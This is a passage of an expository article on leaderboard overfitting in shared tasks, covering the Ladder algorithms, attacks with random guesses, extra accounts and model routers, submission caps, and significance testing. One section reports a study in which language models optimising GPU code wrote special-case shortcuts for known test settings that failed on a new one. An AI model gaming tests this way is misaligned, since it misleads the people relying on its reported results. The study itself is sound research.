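4. Otherwise, leave R unchanged.
5. Display R and wait for the next submission.

If the Ladder's step is one point, a team whose submissions score 70.3, 70.9, 71.4, 71.1 and 72.6 sees 70, 70, 71, 71 and 73. It never learns that its second submission was slightly better than its first, or that its fourth was slightly worse than its third. The random-guess attack depends on such small differences. Under the Ladder, the attacker soon stops learning anything, because each new best score makes the next one less likely.

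The algorithm has a more modest aim than an ordinary leaderboard. It doesn't estimate the accuracy of every submission, only of the best one so far. Blum and Hardt measure its error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission up to then. They prove that with a suitable step this error is very likely to be at most of the order of

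(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

however the team chooses its k submissions. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, as it did without feedback.

The proof counts the possible histories of the displayed score. Each rise in R is at least one step of size η, so R can rise at most about 1/η times. A list of the submissions at which R rose, with the new value each time, records everything the team has learned. With a one-point step and a starting score of 70%, the list has at most 30 further entries, however many files the team submits. There are few enough possible lists for the union bound to cover all of them, together with every submission they could lead to.

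The cube root comes from balancing two errors that depend on the step size η. Small steps let the displayed score rise many times, which reveals more about the labels and lets the random error grow to about √(log k/(ηn)). Large steps make the displayed score coarse, with an error of about η. Setting the two errors equal gives η³ = log k/n.

This makes the guarantee weak for tests of ordinary size. Leaving out the logarithm, Zheng calculates that a precision of ten points requires 1,000 test items and one point requires a million. Including the logarithm raises the ten-point requirement to nearly 18,000 items, assuming 100 submissions and 95% confidence. Many shared tasks have a few thousand items and leading teams one or two points apart, so the theorem can't guarantee that their rankings are correct. However, the guarantee holds even against the worst conceivable attacker, and the algorithm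 may do much better against real teams.

Teams may not need detailed scores to improve their systems. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that develop machine-learning models on their own. Their version of the Ladder told agents only whether each model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, which ranged from census records to language modelling, these agents did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better, on data that neither had seen.

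Bertran and colleagues also calculated how far the agents' scores could be from the truth. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, about 14 million histories are possible by the seventh improvement, few enough for a useful bound. On the five classification datasets, which had between 5,000 and 50,000 items for scoring, the scores were accurate to within 0.6 to 2.5 points with 95% confidence. They suggest that yes-or-no feedback was enough because the agents mostly chose between quite different strategies with large effects. Exact scores would probably matter more to a team trying to gain the last half-point.

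### Small tests and extra accounts

Organisers rarely know the right step size in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. It compares each new submission, item by item, with the previous best and requires an improvement of one standard error of the difference. It withstood the random-guess attack in their simulation and hardly changed the ranking in a replay of one real competition.

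Zheng found a way to exploit a required improvement that depends on the standard error of the difference between two submissions. If the submissions are nearly identical, that standard error is tiny, and so is the required improvement. An attacker can swap a 1 and a 0 in a submission with n answers. If both become right, the score rises by 2/n, while the required improvement is only about 1.4/n. The attacker can therefore collect correct answers two at a time. A fixed step blocks this attack, because correcting two answers out of 1,000 won't raise the score by a whole point.

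Small tests are vulnerable even without near copies. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) attacked a Ladder of this kind in a task where systems predict a number from a list of measurements, or features. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 features and shuffled the answers so that no feature had a real connection to them. About 40 cases determined the leaderboard score.

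The attacker submitted a model for each feature and noted which one caused the last rise in the displayed score. The attacker then kept that feature, tried adding each of the others, and again noted the last rise. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the displayed error had fallen to about 0.4, compared with about 1 for always guessing the average. On fresh data, the expected error was still close to 1. The Ladder had hidden the failures, but each rise identified a feature that happened to fit those 40 cases.

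Chaibub Neto and colleagues added noise to make the rises harder to spot. Their variant redraws the test results at random, so some cases appear twice and others not at all, and displays the average score over several redraws. Averaging ten redraws left enough noise to hide the rises, but averaging a hundred did not. The noise can't replace a submission limit, because an attacker can submit the same file many times and average the displayed scores. The researchers suggest that organisers using such a method might be able to raise a limit of three submissions to 30 or 300, provided they keep some limit or reject near-identical files.

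Extra accounts are a more basic problem, because the Ladder limits what each account learns. Zheng shows that if one person controls M accounts, the bound on the error becomes:

(M log k/n)^(1/3)

The Ladder, a leaderboard that shows a new score only when a submission clearly beats the account's previous best, is less reliable when one person holds several accounts. Eight accounts double its error bound, and a person who opens a new account for every submission sees a score each time, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Publishing only exact ranks doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker with two accounts can change one answer at a time and watch whether the accounts swap places. Organisers who use the Ladder therefore have to check who is behind each registration and require team members to submit as a team.

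### Adding noise to the Ladder

Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* presents a randomised version, the Shaky Ladder. It adds random noise to the comparison between the new score and the old record, and fresh noise to the displayed score when a submission passes. An attacker therefore cannot be sure whether a rise reflects the labels or the noise. The error falls from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), or from 4.6 points to 2.5 for n = 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms.

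Hardt also shows why the original Ladder couldn't match this. An attacker who already knows the labels of some easy items can answer those wrongly at first and correct them a few at a time, so that each new random file sets a record and the Ladder keeps displaying scores. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the attack. Hardt calls this amount small, which is true for very large tests. It is just under one point for 100,000 items, but 9.5 points for 1,000 items, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring teams in a shared task.

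No method can reduce the error below the order of √(log k/n), because an error of that size remains even if nobody sees any scores. The Shaky Ladder comes closer to this limit than the original Ladder but doesn't reach it.

### When several scores count

Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to explain why adaptive overfitting might be rare in practice. If teams react only when a submission clearly beats their previous best, they behave as though the Ladder were filtering their scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, question whether this protection holds when a leaderboard reports several scores for each system, such as one per language or task.

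With several scores, "best" depends on how much weight each one gets. One of their examples has three systems and two tasks, with these error rates:

| Submission | Errors on task 1 | Errors on task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The third submission does not set a record for average score, so a Ladder that shows only the average would reveal nothing about it. But its task 2 score is the best yet by a wide margin. A leaderboard for people who care only about task 2 would have to report that score, which would give the team new information about the hidden labels.

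Submissions can become best in turn, each by a fixed margin under some weighting of the criteria, and the number that can do so grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the test size that organisers need remains of order log k, but it rises to order √k once the number of criteria is itself about as large as a constant times log k. If submissions increase from 100 to 10,000, log k doubles but √k grows tenfold. Accurately answering k arbitrary questions that each depend on earlier answers also requires a test of order √k, so at that point tracking only the best submission no longer has an advantage. The √k figure assumes that organisers use the best available method of adding noise. Publishing exact scores is worse, as the random-guess attack showed, and requires a test that grows in proportion to k.

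Allouah and Duchi prove that the increase in error remains of order √k even if the leaderboard shows only an approximate winner for each weighting and no scores. They also simulated a leaderboard with 2,000 test items and 4,096 submissions. With 36 criteria, every random submission became best under some weighting, and the 90th-percentile error was more than four times as large as with a single fixed weighting.

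### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

To see whether this could matter outside a simulation, Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four benchmarks for language models, with five to ten criteria each. For each benchmark, they chose two existing models with different strengths and created thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one model or the other at random. They could calculate each router's score from the two models' saved results, so they didn't need to train or run any model. The attack is more general than guessing labels because it also works when systems write free text, as long as each answer has its own score.

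Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of restricted feedback. Scalar feedback showed a router's overall score only when that score set a new record. Pareto feedback showed a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. The attacker kept the routers that looked good and combined them by majority vote into a final router, the only submission that depended on feedback. Allouah and Duchi then tested the final router on held-out questions and repeated the whole procedure 250 times.

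The score gap in the table is the largest difference between the best displayed score and the best score on held-out questions during the attack. The figures are 90th percentiles, so the gap was smaller in nine out of ten trials. A false winner is a final router that ranked above all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False-winner rate, Pareto | False-winner rate, scalar |
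|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| LiveBench | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 1.000 | 0.612 |
| Average | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 0.952 | 0.485 |

Pareto feedback made both problems worse on every benchmark. The difference was largest on HELM Lite, which has ten criteria. In an average trial there, Pareto feedback revealed nearly 13,000 of the random routers, while scalar feedback revealed almost none. Scalar feedback still produced a false winner in three quarters of the trials on LiveBench, where the reused portion had only 204 questions. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every first place the attack won was false.

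Requiring a minimum improvement helps, as it does in the Ladder. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point under some weighting on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 0.668 with Pareto feedback and 0.084 with scalar feedback. Larger thresholds reduced it further but also hid real improvements. They propose a Frontier Ladder, which keeps a submission's results only if they clearly improve the best value under at least one weighting, and adds noise to the results it keeps. Its guarantee requires the test set's size to grow exponentially with the number of criteria, so it suits leaderboards with only a few criteria.

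These were deliberate attacks with budgets of 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than a shared task would normally allow. Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness. Bertran and colleagues list several reasons from earlier research to expect less trouble: competing models tend to make similar predictions, which leaves less luck to exploit, and tasks with many possible labels are harder to attack than tasks with two. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little substantial overfitting in over a hundred real competitions. But much of this evidence comes from leaderboards with a single score, and a team that studies separate results for ten languages after every submission has many more chances to mistake luck for progress.

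## How many submissions do organisers allow, and do the limits work?

Most organisers let teams submit freely while they develop their systems but only a few times on the test data. BEA (2019), a task on correcting grammatical errors, allowed 999 submissions on the development data and two on the test data. ALTA (2024), run by the Australasian Language Technology Association, allowed 100 on the development data and three on the test data. TalentCLEF, a task on matching job titles and skills, did not limit development submissions. In SemEval-2026 Task 5, on the meanings of ambiguous words, Gehring told teams they could submit once a day during the evaluation phase. For its task on finding errors in translations, WMT (2026) combined several limits.

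| Task | Year | Development cap | Test cap | Feedback in the test phase | Which run counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEA | 2019 | 999 | 2 per team | No scores until the official results | The better of the two |
| ALTA | 2024 | 100 per person | 3 per team | Unspecified | The team's first three |
| TalentCLEF | 2025 | None | 6 (Task A), 3 (Task B) | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| TalentCLEF | 2026 | None | 5 (Task A), 3 (Task B) | Unspecified | Unspecified |
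| SemEval Task 5 | 2026 | No daily limit of one | 1 a day | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| WMT error detection | 2026 | No development phase | 5 a day, 10 in all | Agreement with a simple baseline | Up to two that the team keeps |

TalentCLEF's evaluation rules state how many attempts a team gets, but not whether it sees a score after each one. Whether teams see these scores matters more than whether they get five attempts or six.

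### Four kinds of control

A total cap limits how many chances a team has to get a high score by luck. In the earlier example of a test with 1,000 items and independent systems with a true accuracy of 70%, the best of six runs overstates the true accuracy by 1.8 points on average, the best of five by 1.7 and the better of two by 0.8. On such a test, TalentCLEF's cut from six runs to five would hardly reduce the overstatement, while a limit of two would more than halve it.

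A daily cap keeps the total number of submissions low only if the phase is short. SemEval scheduled the evaluation period of Task 5 for 10 to 31 January 2026, so one submission a day allowed about 22 in total, several times what TalentCLEF allowed. In the IOL-AI Challenge, ten a day for a month allowed about 300. A daily cap also favours teams that start early, since a team that joined Task 5 in the last week of January had only seven attempts left. If the organisers extend the deadline, every team gets more attempts, which doesn't happen with a total cap.

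Organisers may also limit the number of final runs, which are the ones that enter the ranking. This limit does little if teams have already seen their test scores, because a team that enters only the best of 22 scored runs has still selected partly for luck. It works much better when teams must choose their final runs without seeing test scores, or when organisers score those runs on separate data.

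Organisers can also control what teams learn after each upload. BEA's teams could see whether the server had processed their file, but not their scores. With exact scores, the random-guess attacker from the previous section would reach about 58% after 60 submissions on a two-label test with 1,000 items, compared with 54% for the best of 60 random files. A cap of 60 thus keeps even a deliberate attack far below the 79% that 1,000 submissions would give, but a gain of eight points over chance would still be enough to reorder most rankings.

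### A leaderboard that checks only the format

WMT's error detection task uses all four controls. Systems read a text and its translation, mark each stretch of the translation that contains an error, and label the error minor or major. Teams could upload results to Codabench from 25 July to 2 August 2026. The limit of five uploads a day would have allowed 45 in total, but WMT also set a total limit of ten. It said the allowance was for failed or mistaken uploads. By the deadline, each team had to delete all but two of its submissions, and the limit of two applied to a whole organisation or research group.

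A few minutes after an upload, the leaderboard showed a score for each language pair. WMT calculated this score by comparing the team's error marks with those of a simple baseline system, and warned participants that the scores did not reflect the outcome of the task. The final ranking uses human annotations instead. A team that scored below 0.1 (the maximum is 1) had reason to suspect a mistake, such as attaching its error marks to the wrong translations.

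Scoring uploads against the baseline's annotations lets a team catch a serious error, such as having scrambled the order of its answers. If organisers hide all scores, the team may not find the error until the results appear, but if they show real scores, it can use its ten uploads to improve its ranking. Scores based on the baseline reveal nothing about the human judgements that the team couldn't have learned by running a similar baseline itself. Tuning a system to raise the displayed score would only teach it to imitate the baseline.

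The check misses small errors. If a program counts characters from one instead of zero, every mark is one character out of place, but the score for a long passage barely changes. A low score can also be a false alarm, because a system much better than the baseline will often disagree with it. A team still has two entries in the final ranking, so it may report the one that scored higher by chance, which adds less than a point in the 1,000-item example.

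### What teams do with their attempts

Participants in the 2023 Eval4NLP task used a generous submission limit unevenly. They had to prompt language models to grade translations and summaries, without fine-tuning and using only models from a fixed list. *Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models as Explainable Metrics* (Leiter, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) reports that 13 participants made 1,048 submissions in the development phase, which lasted almost eight weeks, and that one of them made 417. The organisers suspected that some participants had optimised their methods on the development set, but scores from that phase did not count towards the ranking.

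In the six-day test phase, 11 participants made 248 submissions under a cap of ten a day. Two of them used about 50 each, close to the maximum of 60. Leiter and colleagues explain that a higher cap would have let participants tune too much to the test set, so the results would no longer show how well a method works on new data. They also didn't want a much lower cap, because participants needed room to try several approaches and Codabench sometimes deducted an attempt without computing a score.

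The winner among the small models for translation was far ahead of the other teams. For German, its correlation with human judgements was 0.491, and the next team's was 0.194. A team could not plausibly get a lead that large by picking the luckiest of a few dozen sensible runs. In the summary task, the top two teams with small models had correlations of 0.633 and 0.615 on 671 examples, a gap small enough that it could easily depend on which team had made more attempts.

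Teams also use up much smaller allowances. SemEval-2020 Task 6, on finding definitions in textbooks, gave each participant five attempts per subtask, mainly in case of technical problems. Spala, Miller and colleagues (2020) report in *SemEval-2020 Task 6* that the vast majority used all five, and suspect that many did so strategically to raise their test scores. The published totals, which cover only successful submissions, come to about four per participant in each subtask, so some attempts may have been failed uploads.

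The organisers of that task had scheduled two subtasks for the same 12 days, but CodaLab could run only one phase at a time. They merged the two, which left participants with five attempts for both subtasks together. To get more, participants had to finish the first subtask, ask the organisers, and include their best results from it in every later upload. Spala and colleagues threatened to remove anyone who used the extra attempts to change those earlier results. They recommend that future organisers run subtasks on separate dates or set one quota large enough for both. The organisers of WMT's error detection task instead convert each entry automatically for two related tasks, so teams need no extra uploads.

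Some platforms count failed uploads towards the submission cap and others don't, so comparing two tasks' caps requires knowing which rule applies. BEA allowed two attempts, excluding failed uploads, but Eval4NLP's limit of ten could include them. A rule that counts failures penalises teams for server faults.

Teams can also get around a limit by using several accounts. A team of five people with three attempts each could make 15 submissions. ALTA deals with this by ranking only the first three submissions from the whole team. If it ranked the best three instead, extra accounts would give the team more chances to get a high score by luck. As with the Ladder, the organisers still have to know who belongs to which team.

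### Evidence from Kaggle and image benchmarks

The largest study of real competitions, however, found little need to limit submissions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where companies and teachers set prediction problems. Kaggle randomly splits the test set in two, and participants submit answers for the whole set without knowing which items belong to which part. They see their score on the public part after every submission, but their score on the private part, which decides the ranking, stays hidden until the end. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

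The researchers selected classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, 34 of which used accuracy as the metric. For most of these 34, the average difference between public and private accuracy was no more than two points, and the differences were centred on zero. Five competitions had larger gaps, but the researchers traced them to other faults. In one, the two parts were not random samples of the same data. The others had very little test data, such as a public part with only 90 examples or brain recordings from seven people.

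Overfitting should be worst among the entries with the highest public scores, so the researchers also looked at the top 10% separately. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, the gap was about one point at most. A stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce. These were most common in the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, as expected from adaptive overfitting. But some of the test sets had hundreds of thousands of items, enough to detect a difference too small to matter.

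*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports no noticeable overfitting in the busiest of these competitions, which had 35,247 submissions. It is hard to say how remarkable this is, because the paper gives the size of the competition's public test set as 249,344 in the main text and 696 in the appendix. The result would be surprising if the smaller figure is correct, but roughly what the theory predicts if the larger one is.

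In an earlier replication with similar results, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for years. According to the Kaggle study, they found that the old benchmarks still supported progress and, surprisingly, no sign of adaptive overfitting. However, new images may be harder than the old ones, so if scores fall, it is hard to tell whether overfitting or the added difficulty is the cause. Kaggle's random split avoids this problem. The replication also covered only two benchmarks, and most of the models were of the same type.

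The Kaggle researchers conclude that their results cast doubt on the value of limiting the reuse of test data, which is a fair objection to the view that a few dozen extra submissions will ruin a competition. But the study did not compare competitions with and without limits, and Kaggle normally caps daily submissions. Kaggle participants also have a reason not to optimise for the public score, because they know a hidden score will decide the ranking. Teams don't have that reason in a shared task that shows them their official test scores.

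The researchers tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. SemEval-2026 Task 5 had 942 test stories, and Eval4NLP's summary test was smaller still. The study treats a one-point effect as small, but a difference of that size could decide first place in a close shared task. The researchers chose not to analyse changes in rank, because many nearly equal teams can swap places by chance. The study is therefore good evidence that public scores are usually about right, but it gives little evidence about whether the top-ranked team had the best system.

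### Private tests before a public release

Kaggle records every submission, but Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, let companies keep most of theirs private. Users of the site enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the rating of the one they preferred. It counted ten private variants from Google between January and March 2025 and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Including tests on the site's separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43.

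Singh and colleagues could not see the private ratings, so they had to estimate the advantage by other means. Their simulation is of limited use because they write in one place that ten variants raise the best rating by about 100 points and in another that 20 variants raise it by about 50. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any such number depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The company itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

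Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replies that the margins of error, about 21 points each way, overlap and that the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes the best of several ratings. If these are 95% margins, the highest rating among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high on average. The margins shrink as votes accumulate, which helps explain why LMArena's figure is lower.

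Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it. The two sides disagree about the size of the effect and whether all companies had equal access, but neither disputes that Meta could test many variants.

Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every result and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena preferred to collect fresh votes after a model's release, because those votes aren't biased by how the model was chosen. Under its current policy, the site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several variants but marks a rating as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. This works if the old votes soon become a small share of the total. A shared task with a fixed test set can't reduce the bias this way.

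### How many hidden attempts could a lead survive?

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so they can't subtract the expected inflation from its score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. They assume that every variant is exactly as good as the rival model, then calculate how often the best of k variants would lead by the published margin through luck. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the lead withstands k variants.

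They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models on six public benchmarks. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 were too small to be evidence of a real advantage, even if nobody had tried hidden variants. Accounting for private selection would therefore not change the conclusion for most of the ranking.

The first-place lead was 2.61 times its standard error, which was large enough to test. It survives 27 hidden variants, the number that Singh and colleagues counted for Meta, only if the correlation between any two variants' scores is at least 0.69, or 0.85 after Yang and Chen allow for uncertainty in their other estimates. With the same allowance and a correlation of 0.56, the lead survives only eight variants.

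Outsiders can't easily guess this correlation. In one family of fine-tuned models, it was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the questions. But the ranking gave two benchmarks equal weight, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions, contributed 91% of the random variation in the combined score, for which the correlation was only 0.46. By the formula in the previous section, a correlation of 0.46 instead of 0.90 more than doubles the inflation from picking the best variant. When Yang and Chen treated whole school subjects as the random unit in the larger benchmark, the correlation rose to 0.92, so it also depends on what one assumes a different test would have contained.

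### When a language model does the searching

Yang and Chen's guarantee covers a fixed set of variants, but not variants that a team creates in response to benchmark scores. Language models can now create such variants automatically. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three models write small programs for a graphics processor. In each round, the model proposed a new version, a test program measured its speed on several known settings, and the faster version was kept. Gallego then tested the final version on a setting that the search had not used.

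In 53 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the known settings. In 16 of them (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the new setting. Two of these failures were harmless, because the hardware could not run the program any faster. In most of the others, the model had written special code for the settings it knew, though nobody had asked it to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, added a fast route for cases where a certain parameter equalled two, as it did in every known setting. The final program ran about eight times as fast as the original on those settings but 10% slower than the original when the parameter was three.

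Gallego also proves that a search can inflate its score even if it learns only which of two programs did better, provided that programs can recognise individual test cases. Gallego tested on a different kind of problem, while the unseen data used by Bertran and colleagues came from the same source as the test. This may explain why agents with yes-or-no feedback did well on unseen data in their experiment, which seems to conflict with Gallego's result. A private leaderboard drawn at random from the public test data would not have exposed the special code.

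A submission cap would not have helped much either. Opus 4.7 introduced its fast route in the fourth round, so a limit of five submissions would not have prevented it. Organisers who expect this kind of search need some final test cases that differ from the ones teams have seen.

### What a cap leaves out, and what it costs

A cap on uploads limits how many results the organisers give out, but not how many systems a team tries. In SemEval-2020 Task 6, participants made 279 submissions during training, but they had the development data and the scoring program on their own computers and could run unlimited tests there. Today, a team can have a language model write a thousand prompts overnight, test them all on the development data and upload one.

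This private search does not by itself inflate the test score. If the hidden labels played no part in choosing the prompt, they remain a fair test of it, and only its development score is inflated. The test score can be inflated when a team can score its own systems on the test items, and a cap on submissions would not limit this private scoring. Anyone could do it on the Open LLM Leaderboard because the benchmarks were public, and on Chatbot Arena the site supplied the private ratings. Even in a shared task with hidden labels, a team that has the test inputs can ask a strong model to label them and keep the system that agrees most with those labels.

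A cap also does not equalise effort. If two teams make two submissions each, one may have tried three prompts and the other three thousand. The difference in their scores can be real, but to judge which method is better, readers would need to know how many variants each team tried as well as how many it submitted. Organisers could ask for the number of variants in the system description.

Tight caps hurt newcomers more than experienced teams. A student who has never used the platform is more likely to upload the wrong file, and under a limit of two, that mistake can use up half the allowance. BEA softened this by not counting files that the server rejected and by letting teams practise during development. But a valid file with the wrong contents still counted, and the student might not notice the mistake because scores were hidden. There seems to be no study of how many newcomers such rules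 put off. Strict caps can't be the only reason people drop out, though. Eval4NLP, where many participants were students, allowed ten attempts a day, yet 21 people registered for the test phase and only 11 submitted.

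## How certain is it that the top-ranked system is the best?

Even if every team submits only once, luck can put the wrong system first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two systems with true accuracies of 50% and 50.5% on tests of 500 items, and the worse system won 43% of the time. It would almost never win if the true gap were ten points, so confidence in the top ranking depends on how large the lead is compared with the noise. That noise has several sources, and a bigger test reduces only some of them.

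| Source | What could have come out differently | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | Equally good questions might have suited another system | More items |
| Random model output | The same system might give other answers on a second run | Averaging several runs |
| Human judgement | Other annotators might have given other labels or scores | More annotators per item |
| Combination of subtasks | Another formula might have named another winner | Fixing the formula in advance and publishing the separate results |

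Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how the first two add up:

total variance = variance from the choice of items + variance from random output

Running a system again on the same items measures only the second part, which can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, but even with it set to zero, one agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Tiny rounding differences can change an early word, and the agent may then take a quite different route. Sánchez and colleagues attribute the gap between the two identical IOL-AI entries to the same kind of variation. Averaging five runs would cut this part of the standard error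 by more than half, but it wouldn't show whether the same agent would lead on another 500 problems.

Human judges add noise too. In WMT's 2025 translation task, Kocmi and colleagues had annotators score a shared set of passages, and the correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. In Maasai, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6, yet the organisers' test ranked Gemini significantly higher. Such a test accounts for random variation in the scores, including annotators' slips. It can't detect whether the four annotators consistently favoured one system's style, and another four might have reversed the order.

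### Two systems on the same items

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 1,000 items. On 895 of them, both are right or both are wrong. A alone is right on 60 and B alone on 45, so A leads by 1.5 points. The 895 shared results give no clue about which system is better, so McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the other 105. If the systems were equally good, each of these items would favour A or B like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √105, or about 10.2. The observed difference is 15:

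z = (60 − 45)/√(60 + 45) ≈ 1.46

Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 14% of the time (p ≈ 0.14). That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result doesn't establish which system is better. To meet the threshold, A would have needed to win the 105 items by 63 to 42.

The same lead can be much stronger evidence. If A alone were right on 20 items and B alone on 5, A would still lead by 1.5 points, but z would be 3 and p about 0.003. A reader who sees only the two accuracies can't tell these cases apart.

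Separate error bars don't help much either. At an accuracy of around 70%, each system's 95% interval extends 2.8 points either way, so the intervals overlap heavily in both cases. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) explains that separate intervals ignore the fact that both systems were tested on the same hard and easy items. It adds that a paired test can also find no significant difference between systems whose intervals don't overlap. With ordinary intervals that is hardly possible, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two systems' standard errors.

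HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang calculates that a lead must reach 11 points to be significant if the two scores are treated as unrelated. A paired comparison lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining it with averaging over many answers per problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

If only the accuracies are available, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two systems is roughly that of one system's score. The rule comes from comparisons of many thousands of model pairs. On 1,000 items at 70% accuracy, that standard error is 1.45 points, so a lead should be at least 2.8 points. A and B agreed more often than the rule assumes, so a smaller lead would be enough for them.

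Organisers can do a similar calculation before the event to choose the size of the test. If two systems disagree on 10.5% of items and one is truly 1.5 points better, a test needs about 3,700 items to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend this kind of power analysis to decide how many times to run each agent.

### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test works only for answers that are right or wrong. For an F-score, or an average over several tasks, researchers often use the paired bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of a new test. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) follows the usual steps, which for A and B would be:

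1. Draw 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 in the test, returning each one before the next draw, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. Score both systems on this same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

A would lead in about 93% of the draws, and the range would run from about −0.5 to 3.5 points. That range includes zero, so the bootstrap, like McNemar's test, leaves the order uncertain.

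Both methods assume that the items are independent, which is often untrue. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models' research proposals in 1,200 pairs, but the pairs came in 200 groups of six, and those in each group shared the same background literature. Redrawing whole groups instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. The order of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 redraws because the gaps between them were large enough.

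A narrow lead might not pass such a check. In WMT's 2025 test set, all 85 English literary passages came from the first two chapters of one amateur story. A system whose style suited that story could gain an advantage on all of them, and a statistical test that treats the passages as independent evidence would overstate how certain its lead is.

### Significance clusters

WMT uses paired tests to group systems into clusters. Kocmi and colleagues sort the systems by average human score, then compare each system with those above and below it until they reach one that differs significantly. This gives each system a range of possible ranks. A new cluster begins wherever no system's range crosses the boundary between two adjacent ranks. For English to Italian, four systems scored between 78.7 and 79.4, and all have the range 1–4. The next system scored 75.5 and has the range 5–7, so the first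 four form a cluster and share first place.

A cluster can contain systems that differ significantly from each other. For Czech to Ukrainian, Gemini 2.5 Pro (92.9) was significantly better than Shy-hunyuan-MT (91.8), but GPT-4.1 (92.1) did not differ significantly from either. GPT-4.1's range overlaps with both of the others, so all three are in the top cluster.

The test results can also differ from what the averages in the table suggest. For English to Chinese, the test separated Algharb (88.4) from Shy-hunyuan-MT (88.2), but not Shy-hunyuan-MT from Claude 4 (86.9). Kocmi and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score differences on individual passages by size and uses those ranks instead of the sizes themselves. A few very poorly translated passages can therefore lower a system's average a lot but affect the test much less. Organisers who want the clusters to match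 the displayed averages can use a paired bootstrap instead, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) does.

The number of clusters depends on how people judge the translations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares three sets of judgements of the same eight systems. WMT's annotations gave four clusters, a repeat with the same type of annotation gave five, and the paper's new protocol gave eight, one per system. More clusters mean the judges' preferences were more consistent, but judges can consistently favour the wrong qualities.

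With many teams, some differences will look significant by chance. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, a test with a 5% threshold would still find significant differences in nine or ten pairs on average. A stricter threshold prevents most of these errors but leaves more pairs without a clear order. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) describes the MARIO challenge on eye scans, whose organisers ran McNemar's test on every pair of teams and corrected for the number of comparisons. On one task, the winner at the French site differed significantly from every other team, but the test found few significant differences among the teams ranked third to ninth. On another task, no team, including the top-ranked one, could reliably tell stable patients from the rest.

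### The winner's curse across teams

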